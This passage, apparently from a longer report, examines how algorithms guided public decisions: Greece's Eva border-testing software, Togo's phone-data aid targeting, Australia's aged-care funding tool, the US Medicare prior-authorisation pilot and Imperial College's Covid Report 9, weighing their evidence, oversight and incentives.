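Eva reserved some tests for groups with little data. If it had tested only the riskiest groups, it would soon have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a new outbreak among them. Advertisers use similar methods to place ads on social media (Medical Xpress, 2021).

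### A hundred tests for two groups

Suppose an airport has 100 tests and plenty of arrivals from two invented countries, Arland and Borland. In the past fortnight, 15 of 1,800 tests on travellers from Arland were positive, and so were none of 40 tests on travellers from Borland. In similar countries the average infection rate is 0.5 per cent, and the software counts this average as 200 extra tests with one positive result:

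estimated rate = (positives + 1) ÷ (tests + 200)

This gives 16 ÷ 2,000, or 0.80 per cent, for Arland and 1 ÷ 240, or 0.42 per cent, for Borland. Forty negative tests are too few to show that Borland is safe.

Eva gave each group a score that rose with both its estimated rate and the uncertainty of the estimate. The real formula is more complicated, but a simple version adds a bonus for uncertainty:

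bonus = 2 × √(estimated rate ÷ (tests + 200))

| | Arland | Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated infection rate | 0.80% | 0.42% |
| Bonus for uncertainty | 0.40% | 0.83% |
| **Starting score** | **1.20%** | **1.25%** |
| **Tests today** | **64** | **36** |

Borland starts with a slightly higher score, so its travellers get the first tests. The results will take up to two days, but the software lowers Borland's bonus as soon as it assigns each test, because it counts the information that test will provide. After 32 tests Borland's score falls below Arland's, and Arland's travellers get most of the remaining tests.

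Giving all 100 tests to Arland would find 0.8 infected people on average, while splitting them would find about 0.66. Greece would give up about a sixth of that day's expected cases to learn more about Borland. In practice, the loss was similar. About 40 per cent of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a policy of always testing the riskiest people would have skipped, and the average infection rate among those tested was about 20 per cent lower as a result.

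### How much better Eva did

In the main evaluation, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimated that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36.

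They also compared Eva with rules that would have tested people according to their home country's published figures. In the peak season, Eva found 1.45 times as many infected travellers as a rule using cases per head would have, 1.37 times as many as one using deaths, and 1.25 times as many as one using the share of positive tests. In October, its advantage over these rules was only 9 to 14 per cent.

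Greece never used any of the alternatives, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have found. Suppose 400 people arrive from Arland and 600 from Borland each day. Eva tests 64 of the first group, or 16 per cent, and 36 of the second, or 6 per cent. Random testing would cover 10 per cent of both. If over some weeks Eva finds 16 infected people from Arland and 3 from Borland, the estimate for random testing is:

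16 × (10 ÷ 16) + 3 × (10 ÷ 6) = 15

Eva found 19, or 1.27 times as many. The method works because Eva picked people at random within each group, so those it tested can represent those it did not. It doesn't require Eva's estimates of infection rates to be right. Random testing would have found an estimated 54.1 per cent as many cases as Eva in the peak season, give or take 8.7 percentage points.

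Published figures were poor predictors of risk among travellers, partly because tourists differ from the general population. German visitors to Greece were younger than Germans as a whole. Official case counts also typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers. When the researchers tried to predict from published figures which countries were high-risk, most of their models did barely better than chance. But they used Eva's estimates to decide which countries counted as high-risk, and errors in those estimates would make any other predictor look worse.

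The people who designed Eva also evaluated it, and several of them sat on the government's Covid taskforce. They published their code and summary data, but not the number of infections.

The evaluation shows that Eva beat simpler rules, but neither set of comparisons tested it against human judgement. Nobody knows how an experienced official with the same data and number of tests would have done. Border agents also chose some travellers to test, 0.6 per cent of arrivals, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

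### What Greek officials kept for themselves

Officials chose the objective, which was to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible, and set the number of tests at each port. They also decided which countries to put on a "grey list". Travellers from those countries had to show a negative test before they came. Eva only suggested countries for the list, which the Covid taskforce then discussed, and the prime minister's office had to approve the decision. The designers could in theory have calculated an ideal cut-off for listing a country, but officials wanted room to weigh other factors.

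Greece put ten countries on the list that summer. A week after a listing, arrivals from that country were about 39 per cent lower on average than they would otherwise have been, so each decision cost the tourist industry money. The researchers estimated that listing countries early kept out infected travellers equal in number to 6.7 per cent of those Eva caught. They assumed that without Eva, Greece would have listed the same countries nine days later.

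The designers also had to explain why Eva assigned tests to groups that looked fairly safe. They showed each group's estimated infection rate on officials' dashboards, with a range around it, so that officials could see how uncertain some of the estimates were. Ministries came to trust the estimates enough to use them to decide where in Greece to send mobile testing teams.

### How Togo found its poorest phone users

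Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, launched a cash programme called Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language) in April 2020. The government had no register of household incomes, and the last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. It therefore used the occupations listed on the voter roll to find informal workers around the capital, Lomé, where the lockdown had stopped them from working. It paid women about $22.50 a month and men about $20, through their phones.

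That autumn the government wanted to give money from the charity GiveDirectly to poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government choose recipients in two steps.

They first used wealth estimates that other software had made from satellite images for each square of the country 2.4 kilometres across. Averaging these estimates by canton, Togo's smallest administrative area, let the government identify the 100 poorest of its 397 cantons.

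They then surveyed 8,915 phone users in those areas about their possessions and living conditions, and matched the answers to the users' phone records. The records showed when and where people called, how many contacts they had, how much data they used and how they moved mobile money, but not what they said. They used machine learning to find combinations of these details that went with poverty, and from them estimated the wealth of every subscriber in the country. Where people made their calls was the most useful detail for the estimates, and night-time calling also helped. There was enough money for 29 per cent of those who registered in the 100 cantons, so it went to those with the lowest estimated wealth.

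### Who was wrongly left out

Aiken and colleagues used survey data to simulate several methods for both the rural programme and a hypothetical national one. The table shows the percentage of the poorest 29 per cent that each method missed.

| Method | Rural | National |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
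| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78 | 76 |
| Farm workers | 59 | 48 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |
| Register of household possessions | 70 | 46 |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | – | 40 |
| Register with a detailed means test | – | 37 |

The phone method missed between 4 and 21 per cent fewer of the poorest people than choosing whole areas to receive aid. In the national simulation, it missed between 9 and 35 per cent more than methods that need a full household register. Togo had no such register and no time to build one, and registers go out of date, so a means test based on one would probably have done worse in practice than in the simulation.

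The phone method was the best option available to Togo in rural areas, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Many of its mistakes were between people who were about equally poor, since 76 per cent of those in the rural survey fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day. The rural survey also did not measure spending directly. The researchers estimated it from possessions and other facts, using a formula that explains about half of the differences between households, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in that estimate.

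The row for farm workers deserves more attention than the researchers gave it. Paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone method nationally and somewhat worse in the rural programme. Togo's voter roll already listed occupations, and a recent survey had shown that farm workers were the poorest group. Anyone could have understood a rule based on occupation and checked whether it had been applied correctly.

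### Objections to the phone method

These figures cover only people with phones. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of rural women. Sharing a phone was common and allowed if each person had their own SIM card and voter card, but someone with no access to a phone could not get the money under any of the methods. The researchers found that the software was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but they could not check this for people without phone records.

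Many others dropped out before the software ranked anyone. Only about 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 28 per cent of those who tried never succeeded. Twenty-seven per cent of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent calls or texts, so the software had no score for them.

The criteria were also hard to explain, because each score combined hundreds of measures of phone use. Aiken and colleagues published the method and the most influential features, but a rejected applicant could not have worked out which measures had counted against her, or shown that they gave a false picture of her income. A simple rule would be easier to explain, but if people knew that low spending on calls qualified them for cash, as in one method the researchers tested, some would make fewer calls before the next round.

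Consent is a more serious problem. The researchers got permission from the people they surveyed before matching their answers to phone records, but the software then scored millions of subscribers who had not taken part in the survey. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers at the University of California, Berkeley, but acknowledged that others can often identify some of the people in such data. The risk grows the longer anyone keeps the records, and a list of the country's poorest phone users could interest lenders or political parties long after the emergency. Greece's travel form had a published privacy policy that let people ask for their data to be deleted.

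Togo also depended on outsiders. Academics in the United States and Germany built the method, and two phone companies supplied the records. When the researchers tested the software with data about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the gain over selecting whole areas for aid. To keep the method working, a government needs new surveys and people who can retrain the software.

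### Why these systems were easier to accept

Eva selected which travellers to test, and a laboratory then checked whether they were infected. A healthy traveller who was selected had to take a swab test and isolate for a day or two, but the result showed that she was not infected. Travellers who were not selected suffered no harm that they could see. In Israel, the phone match was the only evidence, and a person who was wrongly matched had to persuade the ministry of the mistake.

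The stakes were higher in Togo, but the people who lost out were harder to notice. An English pupil could compare the calculated grade with the teacher's, and Stanford's residents worked in the same building as the people who got the doses. A Togolese woman without a phone received no score or rejection letter. Novissi also handed out new money, so people who missed out did not lose something they thought they had earned, such as a grade or a place in a queue.

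Low visibility therefore explains the quiet reception at least as well as public approval does. The evaluations measured infections found and poor people reached, so they can't show which explanation is right. Greek officials had good reasons to trust Eva because they met its designers twice a week and saw its estimates, but travellers and Togolese applicants had no such access.

### What it costs to refuse

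After the backlash over England's exam grades, the Office for Statistics Regulation feared that governments would give up useful models to avoid another. The results in Greece and Togo give some idea of the benefits that could be lost if they did.

Greece tested about 5,400 people a day at the peak of the season. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta put the positive rate at one or two in 1,000 over the summer. That suggests the tests caught 5 to 11 infected people a day, while random testing would have caught 3 to 6. Over the eight peak weeks, random testing would have missed very roughly another 140 to 280 infected travellers, each of whom could have passed the virus on. Running the software cost at most $25 a day, though the laboratories and staff cost far more.

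Eva was no substitute for more tests, however. Testing a sixth of arrivals at random would find about a sixth of the infected ones. Eva found 1.85 times as many, which is still less than a third, so most infected travellers entered the country without a test.

Beyond these two cases, much of the evidence for letting software guide epidemic policy comes from simulations. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, reports that such software balanced lives against economic damage more cheaply than rules of thumb or expert opinion. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (2026) describes a study in which software chose when to close schools during a simulated influenza epidemic in Britain and came close to the best possible results. Simulations leave out much of what made Eva difficult, such as late laboratory results and officials who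 needed convincing.

How much Togo's poorest people would have lost if the government had rejected the phone method depends on what it would have done instead. The rural plan was to pay about 60,000 people. By the survey estimates, the phone method would have sent about 8,400 more of those payments to the poorest group than picking whole cantons would have, and about 3,600 more than paying farm workers. Paying farm workers would have meant giving up those 3,600 payments, but applicants would have understood the rule and the government wouldn't have needed anyone's phone records.

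## Algorithms in Australian aged care and US Medicare

Australia and the United States now use algorithms to help decide which older people get publicly funded care. These are ordinary health-spending decisions rather than pandemic measures, so neither government can blame mistakes on the rush of an emergency. Since November 2025, professionals in Australia who disagree with the algorithm about home-care funding have not been allowed to overrule it. In the American programme, a clinician must review each refusal, but the clinician works for a company that earns a share of what Medicare saves.

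### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025 and pays for help that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. It has eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A person placed one level too low can lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

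An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. Assessors can do this online, in an app or first on paper, according to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of mobility and memory, which assessors use as needed. An algorithm then considers three things, which officials described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026):

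- what the person can and cannot do
- how much of the help they need they already get
- "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of people who are otherwise similar.

Suppose Joan and Pat both need help to wash and cook. Joan's daughter lives with her and helps with both, while Pat lives alone, so Pat has more unmet need. If Pat also had a complicating illness, the third step might raise her level further. A separate algorithm rates how urgent each case is, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

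HelloCare (2025) reported that the department describes the tool as a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That describes the first two steps well, which the government's Aged Care Rules set out in full. The third step uses regression equations, which are statistical formulas fitted to data, and the Rules omit them. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Experts could do so if the department gave them the equations, but an applicant could not work out her own level from the Rules alone.

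The department published some of the calculation rules on 6 October 2026, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, thought it was still unclear whether those rules were enough for an independent check.

### What the department tested

To develop the algorithm, the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system alongside funding decisions for a time before letting it determine them. Their brief did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They noted that assessors had completed very few of the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial.

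The trial supplied data for the algorithm but did not test the finished version. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that a Senate hearing later established that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, Anderson found that government statements gave the impression that trials and consultation had covered the current model, when they had covered earlier ones.

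A proper test would compare the funding levels with the care people turned out to need and with how well they did at those levels. Hindustan Times found no public evidence of such a study. Instead, experts had estimated how much support each set of answers called for. According to the article, the algorithm may set funding lower than experts would and may underestimate problems with memory and thinking.

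### Why assessors cannot change the result

A human official, called an assessment delegate, still formally makes the decision. After each assessment, the delegate approves the services and sets the funding level under the Aged Care Act 2024. The delegate must apply the criteria in the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which Sam Rae, the aged care minister, signed on 23 September 2025. The department reads section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing only the ongoing level the algorithm produces. It told assessors that if the algorithm recommended level 5, they had to accept it.

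Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

The software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and take up any breaches with the assessors' employers. The ban therefore depended on the Rules and the department's control over its contractors, not on the software.

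Officials told the assessment organisations about the ban on 31 October, the day before the programme began. A Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Yet the department's May 2025 guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the result, HelloCare reported. Officials were still discussing the wording by email in mid-October. Anderson concluded that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, Orange City Life reported.

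### The case for consistency

The department argues that people with similar needs should get the same money. This is a serious argument, because an older person's care funding should not depend on whether their assessor was generous or strict. England's exam regulator distrusted teachers' grades for similar reasons.

Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reported that the department has also attributed wrong results to what assessors entered.

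But a result that depends on assessors' answers can only be as consistent as those answers. Two assessors who judge the same woman's memory differently may still give her different levels. Anderson found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts. An assessor who expects the wrong result also has a reason to exaggerate the answers, which would make the data less reliable for everyone.

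Assessors told HelloCare (2026) that the process felt like "Russian roulette", and one had resigned in protest. Lynda Henderson represented older people in the group that helped design the tool and now receives home support herself. She said the group had wanted something far more flexible. These accounts come from people who already objected to the system. Anderson did not measure how often the algorithm is clinically wrong, but recommended an independent evaluation to find out.

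### Reviews and their results

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. Liao reported 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
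| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

Of the decisions that the department either confirmed or changed on review, it changed 59 per cent. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the share of all decisions that would be changed is probably much lower. But more than a third of the finalised requests were withdrawn, and some of those people may have had good cases. Families often do not know how the tool arrived at a level, which makes it hard to argue that the level is wrong.

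The Rules may also prevent reviewers from overriding the formula in an ordinary review, as the separate route for exceptional circumstances planned for January 2027 suggests. If so, many of the 132 requests that succeeded may have done so because someone corrected the answers.

### A wait of ten months

Anderson's report describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of 10 to 11 months although her needs were already considerable, according to SocialMag.

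The assessor was the first person who could affect the outcome, by recording how ill she was as far as the questions allowed. The algorithms then set her funding level and priority. Under the May 2025 guidance, an assessor who knew the disease could have adjusted the result at that point. Once the ban took effect, neither the assessor nor the delegate who issued the decision could change it. The delegate could request a correction within 42 days, but only if the assessment contained an error.

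In July 2026 the government announced that assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department. It also let them reopen and amend assessments. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this editing option a "workaround". In this case, correcting inaccurate answers might have shortened the wait, but if the answers were already accurate, the algorithm would produce the same result again.

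The government made one exception in June, creating a priority route for people with motor neurone disease after the tool repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. People with other fast-moving diseases still have to rely on the general formula.

### The position in late 2026

Anderson published his findings on 26 October 2026. He called the department's administration of the system unreasonable and made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm. He doubted that the referral route announced in July was enough. He also found that the department had not carried out the Robodebt commission's recommendations on transparency.

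In an interim report, a Senate committee also called for a human override, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, has introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. It would also require each decision notice to explain how the tool was used. Another bill, from the independent MP Kate Chaney, would set safeguards for automated decisions across the federal government, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

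Ministers have promised to consider Anderson's report and to release an independent review of the assessments in the first half of 2027.

### Prior approval comes to Medicare

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a treatment. Private insurers often require it, and some people choose traditional Medicare to avoid it.

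In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported that the pilot covers 13 services. These include steroid injections into the spine, skin substitutes, neck bone fusion, nerve-stimulating implants and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*.

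To request approval for a treatment, a doctor sends the patient's records to a technology company that CMS has chosen for the state. The company uses AI to help check the request against Medicare's coverage rules, and CMS says the answer should come within 72 hours. If the AI recommends refusal, a clinician at the company must review the case (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). Doctors may treat the patient without asking first, but HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* warned that the company can then reject the claim and leave the patient with the bill. Doctors whose requests are nearly always approved may later be exempt.

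CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). CMS says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

The government has evidence of waste. Knowles cited an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. The health department's inspector general found that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years and raised concerns about fraud. Unnecessary treatment can also hurt patients, because surgery and spinal injections carry risks. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the purpose was to give people the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you".

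### Three refusals in Seattle

An 83-year-old man in Seattle has a narrowed spinal canal that presses on his nerves and makes standing painful. His doctor recommended a minor procedure to relieve the pressure, and the plan included a steroid injection that needed approval. Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that the programme refused the injection in February 2026, which blocked the whole procedure.

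His doctors sent more documents and asked a second time, then a third, but the company refused every request. He told Knowles that he learned of the AI's role only at the third refusal and was outraged to find a "bot" making the decision.

The official rule required a person to be involved in these refusals. The company's clinician could have approved the injection at any of the three attempts. If the company followed the rule, a clinician saw his request each time and agreed with the refusal. That may have been careful medical judgement or automation bias in someone with many files to clear, and a patient who is told only the decision cannot tell which.

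His own doctor, who had examined him, could not overrule the company. A doctor can ask to speak to the company's clinician or file an appeal, but doctors in Washington said appeals could take weeks (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*).

### Delays, refusals and lost treatment

The complaints go beyond one patient. Washington's state medical association told Knowles that some people had waited four weeks or more. An executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks, and doctors in Arizona reported spending over an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation about a refusal. CBS News described a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for an injection that used to take one trip. He did not return when his clinic asked him to come back to fill in a form.

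Federal and company officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests in Texas won approval at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which cited a Washington Post investigation. Doctors can supply missing documents and try again, so not all of the other 38 per cent were final refusals, but each further attempt takes staff time and keeps the patient waiting. Cohere Health, the company handling the Texas requests, says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care.

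CMS knew about some of the problems early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and obtained about 1,800 pages. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, they show that in the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct faults, including slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Representative Suzan DelBene has sponsored a bill to roll back the pilot.

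The best evidence on the programme's effects comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, two health researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so the approval requirement is the likely cause. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care.

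The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI. Requiring the same forms but having people review them might have reduced treatment as much, because some doctors and patients would have given up.

### Budgets and incentives

Some of these harms would remain even if the software made no mistakes. In Australia, the algorithm sets the order of the queue, but the queue's length depends on how much care the government funds and how much providers can deliver. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics, and more than 6,400 had died while waiting. Letting assessors override the algorithm could move the mother with the neurological disease forward, but unless the government funded more places, others would wait longer.

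Rae said the government had doubled the aged-care budget since 2022 and blamed unspent money on a shortage of provider capacity. An MP cited industry figures suggesting providers could take on another 30,000 people. Correcting the algorithm would not settle this dispute, which is about funding and staff.

Cost control may still have influenced the design. Under the previous programme, 293,000 people had built up A$4.2 billion in unspent funding, or about A$14,000 each, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. A government could take this as a sign that assessors had been too generous, though some people may have been unable to find the services they needed. Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the government's advisory panel for the tool, argued that the system was designed to reduce spending. The released documents list budget estimates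 as one use of the trial data, but this is normal for a new programme and does not prove his claim.

In the United States, the payment terms are a more direct problem because a company that earns a percentage of savings has a reason to refuse doubtful requests, whether software or a clinician makes the decision. A 2024 Senate investigation of private Medicare plans had already warned of insurers replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain", as Mondaq noted. CMS could remove the incentive by paying a flat fee for each review, without changing the software.

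The penalty for high appeal rates is a weak check because it depends on patients and doctors appealing. People in pain may give up or pay for the treatment themselves, and busy clinics may stop offering it. Medicare would spend less in each case, but no appeal would be recorded.

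## Epidemic and climate-economy models as advice

Ministers can ignore an epidemic simulation or a climate-economy model, whereas Australian assessors have to accept the funding level that the aged-care algorithm produces. Critics have still claimed that a simulation from Imperial College London dictated Britain's first Covid lockdown, and that a model by the American economist William Nordhaus led governments to tolerate dangerous warming.

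Testing these claims requires separating conditional projections from recommendations. A conditional projection estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as how many people would die in an epidemic if nobody did anything about it. A recommendation adds a judgement about which outcome is worth what it takes to achieve. A doctor who tells a patient how an untreated illness usually ends is making a projection, and if she then advises surgery, she is making a recommendation.

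### How Imperial simulated an epidemic

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. The interventions in the title are measures such as school closures, which reduce contact between people. The team reused a microsimulation they had already published. A microsimulation simulates each person individually instead of calculating totals for a whole population.

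The team gave each simulated person an age, a home and a household, and assigned many of them to a school or workplace. An infected person could pass the virus to people they lived with, to classmates or colleagues, and to others they met in the community, most of whom lived nearby. The team set the contact rates so that about a third of infections happened in each of these settings. The model used random draws to determine who caught the virus, who needed a hospital bed and who died, with risks that rose steeply with age.

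The model represented policies as changes in people's contacts. The team assumed that a sick person who isolated would cut contacts outside the home by three-quarters. If Priya normally has ten contacts a day, three at home and seven elsewhere, isolating would leave her with fewer than five. The team also assumed that only 70 per cent of sick people would isolate, and that only half of households would comply with a request to quarantine together. Closing schools removed contacts between pupils but added some at home and in the community.

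### A figure for a country that does nothing

The main runs started with each case infecting 2.4 other people. With no restrictions, and with nobody changing their behaviour out of fear, about four-fifths of the population would catch the virus, and a little under 1 per cent of those infected would die. A rough multiplication for Great Britain gives a similar result to the simulation:

65 million × 0.8 × 0.01 = 520,000

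Report 9's own figure was about 510,000 deaths "in an unmitigated epidemic", as quoted in Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020). The figure excludes the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals were overwhelmed. Report 9 treated the no-action case as unlikely, because frightened people would stay at home whatever the government did, and used it as a baseline for comparing policies.

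The comparisons took up most of the results. The table shows Report 9's estimates of the effect of several temporary packages if the government introduced them once there had been 100 intensive care cases.

| Package | Cut in peak intensive care beds | Cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Close schools and universities | 14% | 2% |
| Isolate cases | 33% | 17% |
| Isolate cases and quarantine their households | 53% | 31% |
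| The same, plus distancing for over-70s | 67% | 49% |
| The same, plus school and university closures | 69% | 29% |

In the last row, adding school closures saved fewer lives, probably because the measures ended after a few months. With schools closed too, fewer people caught the virus in the first wave, so more could catch it in the next one.

Even with the package that saved the most lives, Report 9 projected about 250,000 deaths and a peak need for about 59,000 intensive care beds, many times what Britain had. The team therefore simulated restrictions that came on and off for two years, depending on how many patients were in intensive care. In one set of these runs, total deaths ranged from 39,000 to 98,000, and social distancing was in force for 68 to 81 per cent of the time.

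For the same virus and population, the projected death toll varied thirteenfold depending on what the government did. Britain did act, so the much lower actual death toll does not show that the projection of 510,000 was wrong.

### What the simulation left out

The simulation in Report 9 counted Covid infections, hospital beds and Covid deaths, but not lost schooling, failed businesses, loneliness or cancers that doctors found too late. A government that chose the policy with the fewest deaths in the report would have given those other harms no weight.

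The authors acknowledged that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications, and warned that long restrictions would have profound social and economic effects. But they also concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy at the time, which moved them from projection to recommendation. The projected demand for intensive care gave them a strong reason, but the conclusion also required a judgment about how much disruption was worth accepting, which their simulation could not inform.

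### The dispute over the code

Imperial released a tidied version of the code some weeks after Report 9. Software engineers complained that it was hard to read and poorly tested, and that it could give different results from identical settings. Some variation is normal, because the simulation uses random draws and researchers average over many runs. But a run should repeat exactly if a programmer fixes the starting point of the random draws, and it did not always do so. Some critics wanted the government to disregard the results.

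*CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the results tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent researcher runs the authors' code and compares the output with the published results.

This answers the suspicion that the published numbers had not come from the code. It does not show that the assumptions were right, since a simulation with the wrong death rate will produce the same wrong answer every time. The headline figure also depended very little on the quality of the programming, as the multiplication above suggests. Disputing it meant disputing the infection rate, the death rate or the assumption that people would carry on as normal. The comparisons between policies depended far more on the simulation's details.

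### Did the model order the lockdown?

The government changed its policy on the day Report 9 was published, advising people to avoid unnecessary contact. A week later it imposed a mandatory lockdown. On its page for Report 9, the government says the modelling informed policy in Britain and elsewhere.

But ministers' advisers had seen similar work earlier. Imperial prepared *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020) at their request, and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered it on 3 March. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, Baroness Hallett said that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of the population might be infected in a reasonable worst case. They still failed to act with urgency, and she called February 2020 "a lost month". This delay suggests that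 models were not dictating government decisions.

By 13 March, new data showed that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government's existing approach now risked overwhelming the health service. The inquiry rejected the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, but it did not treat the science as having made lockdown unavoidable from the start. It said in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* that the governments' own "acts and omissions" had made lockdowns inevitable.

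SAGE had no power to make policy. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, described its role as giving a consensus view on scientific matters, which left ministers to weigh that view against jobs, schooling and liberty. She thought SAGE worked well overall, but found weaknesses in how its advice reached ministers. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told her that between March and May 2020 it was unclear how scientific advice reached the ministerial groups that ran much of the response. He said the system later improved and officials became able to "ask better questions". Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, set up a separate advisory group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly.

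The modellers also worked separately from the behavioural scientists. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, called the links between the two groups "non-existent initially". This mattered because every simulated policy in Report 9 depended on a guess about how many people would comply.

The modelling clearly influenced the decision. Ministers had detailed projections of deaths, but SAGE's remit did not include estimating the cost of a lockdown in the same detail. It is fair to criticise the government for organising its advice this way, and a better epidemic model would not have corrected the imbalance.

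### The 23,000 deaths

The inquiry then had trouble with a projection of its own. The summary of its November 2025 report said modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper from his group, and the inquiry calculated the number of deaths itself. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the week's delay had led to 23,000 more deaths.

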